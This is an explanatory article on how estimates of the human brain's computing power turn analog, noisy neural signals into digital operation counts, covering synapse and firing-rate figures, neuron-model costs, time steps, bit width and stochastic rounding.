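# Converting the brain's analog, noisy signals into digital operation counts

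## What has to be converted, and the standard calculation

Researchers who estimate the human brain's computing power express what brain tissue does as a number of arithmetic operations per second on a digital computer. They usually count floating-point operations, or FLOPs, and usually do so to compare brains with machines. The AI forecasters Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used such figures to predict when computer hardware would match the human brain. Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the published estimates and made a new one in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long study for the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving).

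Brain signals include voltages that vary smoothly, brief electrical pulses, and releases of chemicals that often fail to happen, none of which is obviously a FLOP. Anyone who wants a total in FLOPs must first decide how many digital operations, on numbers of what size, represent each of these events. This conversion can change the total by more than any uncertainty about the number of cells.

### Signals in the brain

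The human brain has roughly 86 billion signalling cells, called neurons. A typical neuron has a cell body, a tree of dendrites that receive signals, and one long axon that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's outer membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different on the two sides, which produces a voltage called the membrane potential. Proteins called ion channels let particular ions through when open, so the membrane potential changes as the channels open and close.

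If the membrane potential reaches a threshold, voltage-sensitive channels open, ions rush in, and the voltage rises sharply for a moment. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon to its many endings, most of which meet another neuron's dendrites at a synapse, a junction with a thin gap. There the spike lets calcium into the ending. The calcium can make vesicles, small sacs of transmitter chemical, merge with the membrane and empty into the gap. The transmitter binds to receptors on the receiving neuron and channels open there, shifting that neuron's membrane potential slightly towards the threshold at an excitatory synapse or away from it at an inhibitory one.

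A spike arrival, meaning one spike reaching one synapse, does not always release a vesicle. The chance that it releases at least one is the synapse's release probability, and the textbook values that Carlsmith quotes for a single release site range from below 0.1 to above 0.9. Because some arrivals release nothing, neuroscientists usually summarise a synapse by its synaptic weight, which is the average effect of a spike arrival on the receiving neuron's membrane potential. Experience changes this weight over time.

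A computer can record a spike with a single bit, because a spike either happens or does not. The membrane potential varies continuously, so a digital version has to approximate it with a limited set of values at a limited set of moments. Synaptic weights are also graded and need a limited set of values of their own. Transmitter release is random, so a program must either simulate the randomness or use the average release instead. Carlsmith notes some evidence that an axon carries more than "fire or don't fire", so one bit per spike may leave something out. The light-sensitive cells of the retina do not spike at all but release transmitter in graded amounts.

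### FLOPs and bit width

A floating-point number is the digital form of scientific notation, with a string of significant digits (the significand) multiplied by a base raised to an exponent. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is one FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. The basic operation of artificial neural networks is the multiply-accumulate (MAC), which multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running sum, and usually counts as two FLOPs.

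Bit width is the number of binary digits used to store each number. With *n* bits, a computer can represent 2ⁿ different values, so 8 bits allow 256, 16 bits allow 65,536 and 32 bits allow about 4.3 billion. Carlsmith treats a FLOP on 32-bit numbers as standard and one on 16-bit numbers as half precision. A FLOP count alone doesn't specify the bit width, even though 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits is a different amount of digital work from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 32 bits.

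A V100, a graphics processor that sold for about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A computer also needs enough memory and fast links between its chips. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) finds that these now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw processing does. Carlsmith sets these limits aside by assuming enough memory and bandwidth to keep every arithmetic unit busy.

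### The standard calculation

Most estimates that start from the brain's mechanisms are versions of one multiplication:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × average firing rate × operations per spike arrival

Multiplying the first two factors gives the number of spike arrivals per second across the whole brain. The third is the number of digital operations counted for each arrival.

Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, based on roughly 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The wide range is justified, since Zanichelli and colleagues call knowledge of the number of synapses per neuron in different areas of the human brain surprisingly poor.

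Even the number of neurons is uncertain. The usual figure of 86 billion comes from a 2009 count of four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that four brains with that much spread narrow the average only to between 73 and 99 billion, and pointed to a later count of five elderly women's brains that ranged from 62 to 72 billion. Lent (2025), whose group made the later count, responded to the criticism in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* and stood by the usual figure. The disagreement hardly affects the FLOP total, because the highest of the nine counts is only about one and a half times the lowest, while the other inputs are uncertain by factors of ten or more.

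Average firing rates are harder to estimate. Neurons can fire over 100 times a second, and several older estimates used averages that high. Recordings from living brains suggest rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, but these may be overestimates because recording methods detect active cells more readily than silent ones. Carlsmith gives most weight to evidence from the brain's energy use. In 2003, the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, or 0.94 if every assumption is chosen to minimise the energy each spike needs. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith uses a range of 0.1 to 1, but accepts that 10 is possible if Lennie's figures are very inaccurate.

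The remaining quantity is the number of FLOPs to count for each spike that arrives at a synapse. The low value is 1, for adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's membrane potential. No multiplication is necessary because the spike is either there or not. The high value is 100, which covers the 40 FLOPs that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed for the way a synapse's channels open and close over about 20 milliseconds, plus a margin for complications that nobody has yet worked out.

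The middle column below can be calculated by hand. It assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 3,000 synapses each, an average firing rate of once every two seconds, and one addition for each spike that arrives at a synapse.

| | Low end | Worked case | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Spike arrivals per second | 10¹³ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
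| FLOPs per arrival | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ |

The result of the worked example is slightly above the computing capacity of one V100. The full range of estimates spans four powers of ten. Two come from the counts of things in the brain, and two from the rate used to convert those counts into digital operations.

Carlsmith budgets separately for two items besides synapses. The first is the neuron's "firing decision", the process that turns incoming effects into a spike or no spike. This can need substantial compute even though there are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, because a neuron model has to update its voltage continually and not only when a spike arrives. A simple spiking model needs about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron at 1-millisecond steps, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. The much more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the separate ionic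 currents through the membrane, needs about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ for the brain. The second item is learning, for which Carlsmith allows anything from less than 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike arrival. Both budgets have an upper end of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, as the synaptic one does, and Carlsmith leaves the overall range at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ because adding three such rough numbers would be false precision. Carlsmith adds nothing for other forms of signalling, such as slow-acting chemicals and the non-neuronal cells called glia. That is a best guess that relies on what computational neuroscientists tend to emphasise.

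### What "one operation per arrival" takes for granted

An example with invented, round figures shows what is assumed when a spike arrival at a synapse is counted as one FLOP. A receiving neuron sits at −65 millivolts, and a synapse onto it has a weight of 0.5 millivolts. The low-end model handles a spike arrival with one addition, −65 + 0.5 = −64.5. Now suppose that the synapse releases transmitter on only one arrival in four, on average, and that each release moves the voltage by 2 millivolts. The average change per arrival is still 0.5 millivolts, but most arrivals do nothing, and the rest have four times the modeled effect, spread over time. Counting one FLOP therefore assumes that the calculation can leave out the chance of release failure, the size of each release's effect, and its gradual time course.

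Time is one of them. The calculation above is event-driven, meaning it counts an addition only when a spike arrives at a synapse. Clock-driven counting adds an operation for every synapse at every tick of a simulated clock, whether or not a spike has arrived. With 1-millisecond ticks, the synapses in the worked case would require 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is 2,000 times the earlier answer for the same brain firing at the same rate. Carlsmith counts no operations between spikes, admits that a great deal depends on this choice, and notes that various experts routinely count by time steps.

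The addition also needs a bit width. If 8 bits cover a span of 100 millivolts in even steps, each step is about 0.4 millivolts, so a weight of 0.5 millivolts is rounded to one step. With 16 bits, the steps shrink to about 0.0015 millivolts and the rounding error becomes negligible. A designer could also give small weights their own finer scale. Carlsmith cites several estimates of the precision of synapses and membrane potentials, all well below 16 bits, and guesses that 8 would be enough. He doesn't state the precision after that, so the final range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ has no specified bit width.

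The model leaves out randomness by adding 0.5 millivolts at every arrival. A program that kept the randomness would draw a random number at each arrival, compare it with 0.25, and add either 2 millivolts or nothing, which takes a few more operations. The two programs agree on average but not from moment to moment, so a neuron near its threshold may fire in one and stay silent in the other. Carlsmith guesses that the random version would need few extra FLOPs. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the project, also thought the sampling would take little computation. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, considered it an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in ways that a simple draw would miss.

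### Two standards for a good conversion

Whether averaging, rounding a voltage or omitting a millisecond matters depends on what the digital version is for. It might have to reproduce the physical signal, keeping the computed membrane potential within a stated error of the real one over time. Or it might only have to perform the same tasks as well as the brain does, by any internal method.

Carlsmith judges estimates by the task standard, using everyday professional tasks as examples, such as reading a description of a hard software problem and writing working code within an hour, or taking no more than a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*. Zanichelli and colleagues make a related distinction between simulation, which matches a system's outputs, and emulation, which matches them by running the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. In their example, a language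 model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. Emulation is closer to the physical-signal standard but not identical to it, since the chosen level of detail may be fairly coarse.

Reproducing the signal requires more because a physical signal contains detail that doesn't affect the result. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model built to perform tasks can therefore leave out any process that doesn't change those signals. It can also ignore small shifts in spike timing that don't disrupt the brain's own behaviour. A model built to match the voltage must reproduce all of this detail to within its permitted error.

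Ordinary computers show how large the gap can be. A V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip and budgeted one FLOP per transistor per tick to copy its physical activity would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Carlsmith adds that brain parts do not correspond neatly to chip parts, and that the same ignorance could produce an estimate that is too low.

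In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the membrane potential and spikes of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. Carlsmith estimates that the network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, a million times as much as the simple spiking model above, which comes to 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. He gives the result limited weight, partly because the network was trained to make such exact predictions and partly because smaller networks might do as well.

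The task standard takes less computation to meet but is much harder to check. Nobody knows what task most brain circuits perform, so nobody can test whether a simplified neuron still does its part. Researchers instead compare predicted spikes with recorded ones, often requiring the model's error to stay within the neuron's own variation from trial to trial. Because this tests the physical signal rather than the task, it can make details seem necessary when they only have a measurable effect on the spikes. It can also make a bad model look good. Carlsmith compares it to predicting the volume and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce one meaningful sentence.

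The question of how many FLOP/s a brain is "equivalent" to has no single answer, because there are two standards and many levels of detail within each. Carlsmith (2020) illustrates this with a bridge in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter companion piece. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge across a river, and who knows only an old steel one, can sensibly ask how many bricks would be enough. But the question of how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to has no clear answer until they say what the comparison is for. They also can't infer the minimum number of bricks from knowing that 100,000 would be enough.

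The long study considers ways to make the question definite and finds a problem with each. The fewest FLOP/s that could match human performance depends on how efficient an algorithm can be, and the brain gives only indirect evidence about that. Requiring the program to work in a brain-like way raises the question of how brain-like, and any cut-off looks arbitrary. The same problem arises with computer chips. A program that plays *Donkey Kong* "the way" an old 6502 microprocessor does might have to copy the chip's transistors, its logic gates, or only its overall design, and each choice would require a different amount of computation. Limiting the question to systems that people could actually find or train means guessing about future engineering.

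Carlsmith says that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for human-level task performance, given the right software. Carlsmith also gives detailed probabilities for a more specific quantity, the minimum FLOP/s needed to run a model that performs the brain's tasks and has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly its biological role. The probabilities are about 15% for less than 10¹³ FLOP/s, 30% for each of the ranges 10¹³–10¹⁵ and 10¹⁵–10¹⁷, 20% for 10¹⁷–10²¹, and 5% for anything higher.

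## Turning continuous voltage into time steps

A programmer simulating a neuron's membrane potential has to choose how often to update the stored voltage and how many bits to use for it. Shorter time steps require more bits, because the voltage changes less in each step and the stored value must be precise enough to record that change.

### One update of a leaky membrane

The simplest useful model treats the membrane as a capacitor with a leak. Input current charges it, and open channels let the charge drain away, so a neuron left alone drifts back to its resting voltage:

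τ × dV/dt = E − V + D

Here V is the membrane potential, E is the resting voltage, and D is the drive, the shift in voltage that the present input would eventually produce if it stayed constant. The membrane time constant τ is the time a deviation from rest takes to shrink to about 37% of its initial size, and 20 milliseconds is a common round figure. The leaky integrate-and-fire model adds a rule to this equation that when V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V.

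To run the equation on a computer, the simplest recipe (Euler's method) assumes that the slope stays constant for a short step Δt:

V(next) = V + (Δt/τ) × (E − V + D)

The ratio Δt/τ never changes, so the program computes it once. Each update then takes a subtraction, an addition, a multiplication and another addition, or four FLOPs, plus a comparison with the threshold. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counts the same total for a 1-millisecond step. A programmer who measures voltage from rest and scales the inputs in advance needs only one multiplication and one addition. The operation count for even this model can therefore vary by a factor of two under the same biological assumptions.

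Suppose a neuron rests at −65 millivolts, has a threshold of −50 millivolts, and receives a steady drive of 20 millivolts. In the exact solution of the equation, the voltage reaches threshold after 27.7 milliseconds. Euler's method gives 27.7 milliseconds with 0.1-millisecond steps, 28 with 1-millisecond steps, 25 with 5-millisecond steps, and 20 with 10-millisecond steps. The longest step requires a hundredth of the computation of the shortest but puts the spike 28% too early.

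### What limits the step

Euler integration becomes unstable if the time step is too long. Each update multiplies the voltage's distance from its final value by 1 − Δt/τ. When the step is longer than τ, this factor is negative and the voltage overshoots at every update, and beyond 2τ the overshoots grow without limit. For a membrane with a 20-millisecond time constant, that limit is 40 milliseconds, but the fastest process in a model limits the step for the whole model. A synaptic current that decays with a time constant of 2 milliseconds becomes unstable at any step above 4 milliseconds. The membrane's own time constant also shortens when a neuron is busy, because open channels add to the leak.

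The largest stable time step is harder to predict for models with nonlinear equations. Heidarpur, an engineer at the University of Windsor, found that the step at which one popular spiking model becomes unstable depends exponentially on the input current, so a step that works at one input level may fail at another.

Spike timing usually requires a shorter step than stability does. A program that checks the threshold once per step can only time a spike to within one step, unless it does extra computation to estimate when the voltage crossed the threshold. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much precise spike timing matters. Carlsmith cites sensory systems that use spike times precise to a millisecond or less, but guesses that in many contexts the average spike rate is enough.

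The appropriate step size also depends on the purpose of the simulation. In a 1998 study that Carlsmith cites, Hansel and colleagues found that standard solvers needed very small steps, in some conditions about 0.001 milliseconds, to reproduce how neurons synchronise in large integrate-and-fire networks. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith typically uses 1-millisecond steps in models that recognise digits and predict sequences. With 10¹¹ neurons and five operations per neuron per update, 1-millisecond steps would require 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and 0.001-millisecond steps would require 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

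A better solver can avoid some of this computation. Second-order methods sample the slope twice per step, so they do more arithmetic per step but stay accurate over longer steps. *Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations* (Hopkins, Mikaitis and colleagues, 2019) estimates that one published Euler solver with small steps used ten times as many operations as the second-order solver it was meant to improve on. With a given solver, halving the step doubles the number of updates. *The step size impact on the computational cost of spiking neuron* (2017) found that the amount of computation follows a power law in step length for three standard neuron models.

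### What each neuron model costs

Izhikevich compared eleven neuron models by how many operations each needs to simulate one millisecond and how many of 20 known firing behaviours each can produce. These behaviours include bursts, delayed spikes and a firing rate that slows under constant input. The last column below scales some of these models to 10¹¹ neurons.

| Model | Operations per step | Step (ms) | FLOPs per ms | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
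|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4, plus a comparison | 1 | about 5 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 | 13 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo | 18 | 0.25 | 72 | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Morris–Lecar | 60 | 0.1 | 600 | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 | 0.1 | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model needs about 90 times as many operations as Izhikevich's own model. It does roughly nine times as much arithmetic in each step and takes ten times as many steps. The three models that need the fewest operations can take long steps because they reset the voltage once it has climbed high enough, without tracing the shape of the spike. The other three have to follow the voltage as it rises and falls.

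Izhikevich recommends his own model, which can produce all the firing patterns in his list, and calls the leaky integrate-and-fire model one of the worst to use in simulations. Carlsmith adopts the resulting 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as a default for firing decisions but notes that he has not verified the operation counts.

In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long compared the models' costs at the time steps each needs for an accurate solution. Leaky integrate-and-fire was still the cheapest, but the Izhikevich and Hodgkin–Huxley models cost about the same. If so, much of the hundredfold gap between those two in the table comes from letting one run less accurately than the other. The test covered only regular spiking and judged each model against its own exact solution, so it doesn't settle which model, at which step, would be good enough for a brain to do its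 job.

All these totals are also for a program that updates every neuron at every time step. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over several steps and then work out the whole output pattern at once. Sarpeshkar's estimate for the brain goes further and counts one millisecond of Hodgkin–Huxley arithmetic only when a neuron fires. At one spike per neuron per second, that comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the figure in the table. To use such a shortcut, a program would need a way to tell, with little computation, that a neuron is not about to fire.

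### Ticks or arrivals at the synapse

Synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one, so the same choice matters more for them. Carlsmith estimates that updating every synapse each millisecond takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, compared with 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals a second. For a given brain, the ratio is the number of ticks per second divided by the average firing rate. With 1-millisecond ticks and rates of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, the clock-driven count is 1,000 to 10,000 times higher. Using 0.1-millisecond ticks makes the ratio ten times larger.

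A simulation can use different update schemes for neurons and synapses. In the standard calculation, a neuron has 3,000 synapses that each receive a spike every two seconds, so 1,500 spikes reach it every second. Updating the neuron at each arrival would take more updates than the 1,000 per second of a 1-millisecond clock. But each synapse has nothing to process for the two seconds between its spikes. Carlsmith reports that the cortical simulator Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described in 2009 exploits this difference by updating neurons at every tick and synapses only when a spike arrives.

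The program can skip the quiet periods between spikes if it can calculate afterwards what happened in them. Many synaptic quantities decay exponentially. If one has a time constant of 100 milliseconds and the next spike comes after 250 milliseconds, the program multiplies the old value by e^(−2.5), or about 0.08, without losing accuracy. This method fails when several quantities at the synapse keep affecting one another and no formula gives their later values directly, as might happen during learning.

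Carlsmith therefore limits the assumption to synapses whose weights stay fixed between spike arrivals, and estimates the compute for learning separately. Ordinary AI hardware loses much of the possible saving because it still performs multiplications by zero, which Carlsmith treats as an engineering problem rather than a fact about the brain.

### The shape of a synaptic response

Event-driven counting still requires choosing how many operations to count for each arriving spike. A single addition models the spike as an instant jump in the receiving neuron's voltage, whereas the current at a real synapse rises and then falls.

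Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOPs are for computing this rise and fall, which he describes as a "second-order filter", a response that needs two stored quantities, one feeding the other. Two operations per millisecond for the 20 milliseconds he allows would make 40, but that is only a guess at his reasoning. The filter accounts for most of his lower bound for the whole brain, 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That bound assumes 240 trillion synapses, five spikes a second at each, and about 50 FLOPs for each spike that arrives. The ten or so FLOPs beyond the filter's 40 are mostly for learning.

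In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, the neuroscientist agrees that the timing matters, since incoming spikes have to coincide and add up properly. He doubts that a model needs the exact shape or has to recompute it every time, and expects that a programmer could simplify the calculation or leave it out. Carlsmith reports that Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, also sees no need for the details of synaptic conductances.

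A short calculation supports them, at least for a neuron without dendrites. If two synapses produce responses of the same shape, the sum of their responses obeys the same equation as each one alone. The program can therefore keep one pair of running totals for all of a neuron's excitatory synapses and another for all its inhibitory ones. Each arrival requires one addition to a total, and updating each pair takes about four operations per tick, however many synapses feed it. For 10¹¹ neurons at 1-millisecond ticks, updating both pairs takes 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The additions for the 1.5 × 10¹⁴ arrivals per second in the worked case bring this to about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40 FLOPs per arrival, the same arrivals would require 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

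How much computation sharing saves depends on how active the brain is. At the low end of 10¹³ arrivals a second, 40 FLOPs per arrival comes to 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second, which is less than it takes to keep the shared totals running. Sharing also requires the responses to have the same time course, and synapses with different receptors need separate totals.

Simplifying the filter doesn't necessarily reduce the count to one FLOP per arriving spike. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, Pearlmutter pointed out that the probability of release depends on the recent history of spikes at that synapse, which can't go into a shared total because it is specific to the synapse. He was unsure how many more FLOPs this would add. According to Open Philanthropy, Marblestone's best guess remains 10 to 100 FLOPs per arriving spike, because a synapse might adjust its effect according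 to its recent activity, nearby chemicals and the channels present. Marblestone would find thousands of FLOPs very strange, since a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each is somewhat random.

### Dendrites, and a network that imitates one neuron

The models so far give each neuron a single voltage. Real dendrites have different voltages in different places, and some branches produce their own spikes.

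Carlsmith gives a toy calculation, suggested by his adviser Dario Amodei, in which nonlinear processing in dendrites adds very little computation. A neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions and perhaps 10 FLOPs for a final nonlinear step, or 1,010 FLOPs in total. Splitting the inputs among ten dendritic branches, each with its own nonlinear step, raises the total to 1,120. Dendrites form a tree, so there can't be more branch points than inputs, which limits the increase to a factor of about 11.

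That argument depends on the program processing every input at every time step. If the program processes an input only when a spike arrives, 1,000 synapses at one spike a second need about one addition per millisecond. A hundred branches that each need 10 FLOPs every millisecond would then take about 1,000 times as many operations as the synapses. With event-driven counting, any component that still updates at every time step can therefore account for most of the total.

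A much higher estimate comes from a deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) trained to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron. The network has seven layers with 128 channels each, and the neuron model has 1,278 synaptic inputs. For each simulated millisecond, Carlsmith counts about 5.7 million multiply-accumulates in the first layer and 3.4 million in the other six. He rounds the sum to 10 million, which makes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one cell at two FLOPs per multiply-accumulate. The network accounted for about 95% of the variation in the cell body's voltage, with a typical error of 0.7 millivolts.

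The network still takes far less computation than the detailed model it imitates. Beniaguev and colleagues reported that it ran about 2,000 times faster, and from that Carlsmith very loosely estimates 10¹³ FLOP/s per cell for the detailed model. Beniaguev and colleagues also found that most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, channels that respond to voltage as well as to transmitter and stay open for a relatively long time. When they removed the NMDA currents from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate it.

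This is good evidence that NMDA receptors make a neuron's response more complicated. It is weaker evidence about how much computation is needed to reproduce that response, because a smaller network might also work. Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that he would want to know how thoroughly the researchers had searched for one.

Simpler models have imitated other detailed neuron models well. Carlsmith lists a two-layer network from 2003 that explained 94% of the variance in one, compared with 82% for a single-layer network, and a 2018 model with one dendritic nonlinearity that was over 90% accurate. These results make it hard to treat 10²¹ FLOP/s as a requirement for the brain, but they don't show that the seven-layer network uses more computation than necessary, because they involved different cells, inputs and measures of success.

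Nobody has yet tested such detail at full scale. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations on large clusters of graphics processors have approached the size of the human brain, but with simplified biophysics.

### Why the stored voltage needs more bits than the signal

If the membrane potential spans 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, an observer could distinguish roughly 100 levels. That takes log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, in line with published estimates of just under 7. With short time steps, however, storing the voltage takes far more than the 7 or 8 bits needed to distinguish these levels.

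With a 20-millisecond time constant and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a deviation of 1 millivolt from rest should shrink by 0.1/20 of its size, or 0.005 millivolts, in one step. With 8 bits, neighbouring stored values are 0.39 millivolts apart, so ordinary rounding to the nearest one leaves the voltage unchanged. The same thing happens at every later step, so the stored voltage never leaks back toward rest.

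The stored voltage changes only if a step would move it by at least half the spacing between stored values. At 8 bits, a voltage less than 39 millivolts from rest does not change, and every voltage between rest and threshold is within that range.

| Bits | Spacing (mV) | Largest frozen deviation (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39 | 39 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 9.8 |
| 12 | 0.024 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 0.0061 | 0.6 |
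| 16 | 0.0015 | 0.15 |

The program needs 14 bits before a 1-millivolt deviation decays at all. The extra bits hold fractions of a change until the fractions add up to something noticeable, but they carry no information about the neuron. The number of extra bits depends on the time step. With 1-millisecond steps, the same deviation shrinks by 0.05 millivolts per step, and 10 bits are enough. Shortening the step tenfold to place spikes more accurately therefore adds more than three bits to every stored voltage and requires ten times as many updates.

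This complicates the guess that 8-bit operations are adequate for the brain. Eight bits may be enough for synaptic weights, since the program doesn't change them at every time step, leaving learning aside. The voltage needs more bits, and so does any operation that adds a weight directly to it. Storage is hardly affected, because 10¹¹ voltages at 16 bits take 200 gigabytes, while 3 × 10¹⁴ weights at 8 bits take 300 terabytes.

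### Rounding at random

Stochastic rounding makes up for some of the missing bits by rounding up or down at random, with odds that make the average exact. Suppose the stored values are 0.5 millivolts apart and the voltage should fall by 0.005 millivolts. The program lowers it by 0.5 millivolts with probability 1 in 100 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Over many steps the voltage leaks at the correct average rate, though in jumps.

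The jumps add noise, which sets a new minimum on the number of bits. In the worst case, each rounding adds a random error with a standard deviation of half the spacing. The leak erases old errors as new ones arrive, and with these time constants the accumulated error settles at about ten times the error from a single step. At 8 bits the accumulated error is 2 millivolts, twice the neuron's own noise. It falls to about 1 millivolt at 9 bits and about a quarter of a millivolt at 11 bits. Stochastic rounding thus lowers the requirement from 14 bits to between 9 and 11, depending on how much added noise is acceptable.

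Hopkins and colleagues tested the method on SpiNNaker, a computer built at the University of Manchester to simulate spiking neurons. Its processors handle only integers, so it stores fractions in fixed-point form, with a set number of bits after the binary point. The researchers ran the Izhikevich model at 0.1-millisecond steps under constant input, using four solvers and two types of neuron. They compared the time of the 650th spike with the time the same solver gave in 64-bit floating point.

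With 32-bit fixed-point numbers and stochastic rounding, the average error was under 5 milliseconds in all eight combinations after more than a minute of simulated time. Rounding to the nearest value gave errors of 2 to 68 milliseconds, and standard 32-bit floating point gave 3 to 30. Cutting off the extra digits, which the researchers' compiler did by default, made regularly spiking neurons fire 131 to 356 milliseconds early. Each error is tiny at 32 bits, but errors in the same direction add up over hundreds of thousands of steps, while random ones largely cancel.

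The difference was larger at 16 bits. With rounding to the nearest value, the regularly spiking neuron never fired, because one of the model's internal quantities became too small to store and the voltage updates came out as zero. With stochastic rounding it did fire, but the 650th spike came 363 or 889 milliseconds late, depending on the solver. This error of about 1% over the whole run might not matter for a firing rate, but it would ruin any neural code that relies on exact spike times. The 16-bit format left only 7 bits for fractions, and Hopkins and colleagues expect rescaling the intermediate values to improve the result.

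Stochastic rounding worked as well with six random bits per rounding as with the full 15 or 32, and four bits worked with some loss of accuracy. On the existing SpiNNaker chip, one solver took about 30% longer with stochastic rounding than with rounding to the nearest value. The processor in SpiNNaker's successor has no single instruction for rounding a fixed-point number to a chosen number of bits, so *Stochastic Rounding* (2020) describes a small hardware unit to do it.

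Hopkins and colleagues also tried adding a little noise to the neuron's input current once per step, without changing the rounding. This takes much less computation than rounding every product at random, since one of their solvers performs 14 multiplications per step and each would need its own random number. The added noise improved accuracy in most cases, though less reliably than random rounding.

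## How measured noise sets the number of bits

A limited number of bits is good enough for a continuous voltage because the voltage is noisy. If random fluctuations blur a voltage by about 1 millivolt, a digital copy gains nothing by tracking it to a thousandth of a millivolt. The effective precision of a signal is the number of bits needed to label the levels an observer could tell apart despite the noise. It excludes the extra bits a program needs when it uses short time steps.

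### Two ways to count the bits

The quick method divides the signal's range by the size of its noise and takes the base-2 logarithm. For the earlier voltage, with a range of 100 millivolts and 1 millivolt of noise, that is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

The other method comes from the theory of information that Claude Shannon published in 1948. If the noise follows a bell curve and the signal has a fixed average power, the most information that one reading can carry is

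bits per reading = ½ × log₂(1 + SNR)

SNR here is the signal-to-noise ratio in power. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so an amplitude ratio of 100 to 1 is a power ratio of 10,000 to 1, and ½ × log₂(10,001) is again 6.64 bits. The two methods agree because halving the logarithm undoes the squaring. Using the amplitude ratio in Shannon's formula would wrongly give 3.3 bits, and omitting the ½ would give 13.3.

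For the two methods to agree, they must also measure signal and noise in the same way. Shannon's formula uses the standard deviation, or typical size, of each, whereas the quick method often uses the signal's full range. A voltage spread evenly over 100 millivolts has a standard deviation of only 29 millivolts. With 1 millivolt of noise, its power ratio is about 830, which gives 4.9 bits. That is nearly two bits fewer than the quick method gives when it compares the full 100 millivolts with the noise.

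Another choice is how far apart two levels must be before they count as distinct. Dividing the range by the noise puts the levels one standard deviation apart, which is so close that assigning each noisy reading to the nearest level would usually give the wrong one.

| Spacing of levels, in standard deviations of the noise | Levels in 100 mV | Bits | Readings assigned to a wrong level |
|---|---|---|---|
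| 1 | 100 | 6.6 | 62% |
| 2 | 50 | 5.6 | 32% |
| 4 | 25 | 4.6 | 5% |
| 6 | 17 | 4.1 | 0.3% |

A stricter standard can cut the number of levels by a factor of six but lower the estimate by only two and a half bits. Bit estimates are therefore fairly robust, since a twofold error in the noise changes them by one bit.

An observer who watches a noisy signal for longer can also get more bits of effective precision from it, by averaging more independent readings. Averaging *n* readings reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*, which adds ½ × log₂ *n* bits. Four readings therefore add one bit, and sixteen add two.

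### The membrane potential

Manwani, Steinmetz and Koch studied noise in neurons' membranes on the premise that it ultimately limits what a neuron can transmit and process. Estimates of brain computation usually borrow a figure from a 1999 book by Koch, which Carlsmith quotes. Koch doubted that the resolution of any one variable in a neuron, such as its membrane potential or calcium concentration, exceeds a factor of 100 relative to the noise, which he translated as between 6 and 7 bits.

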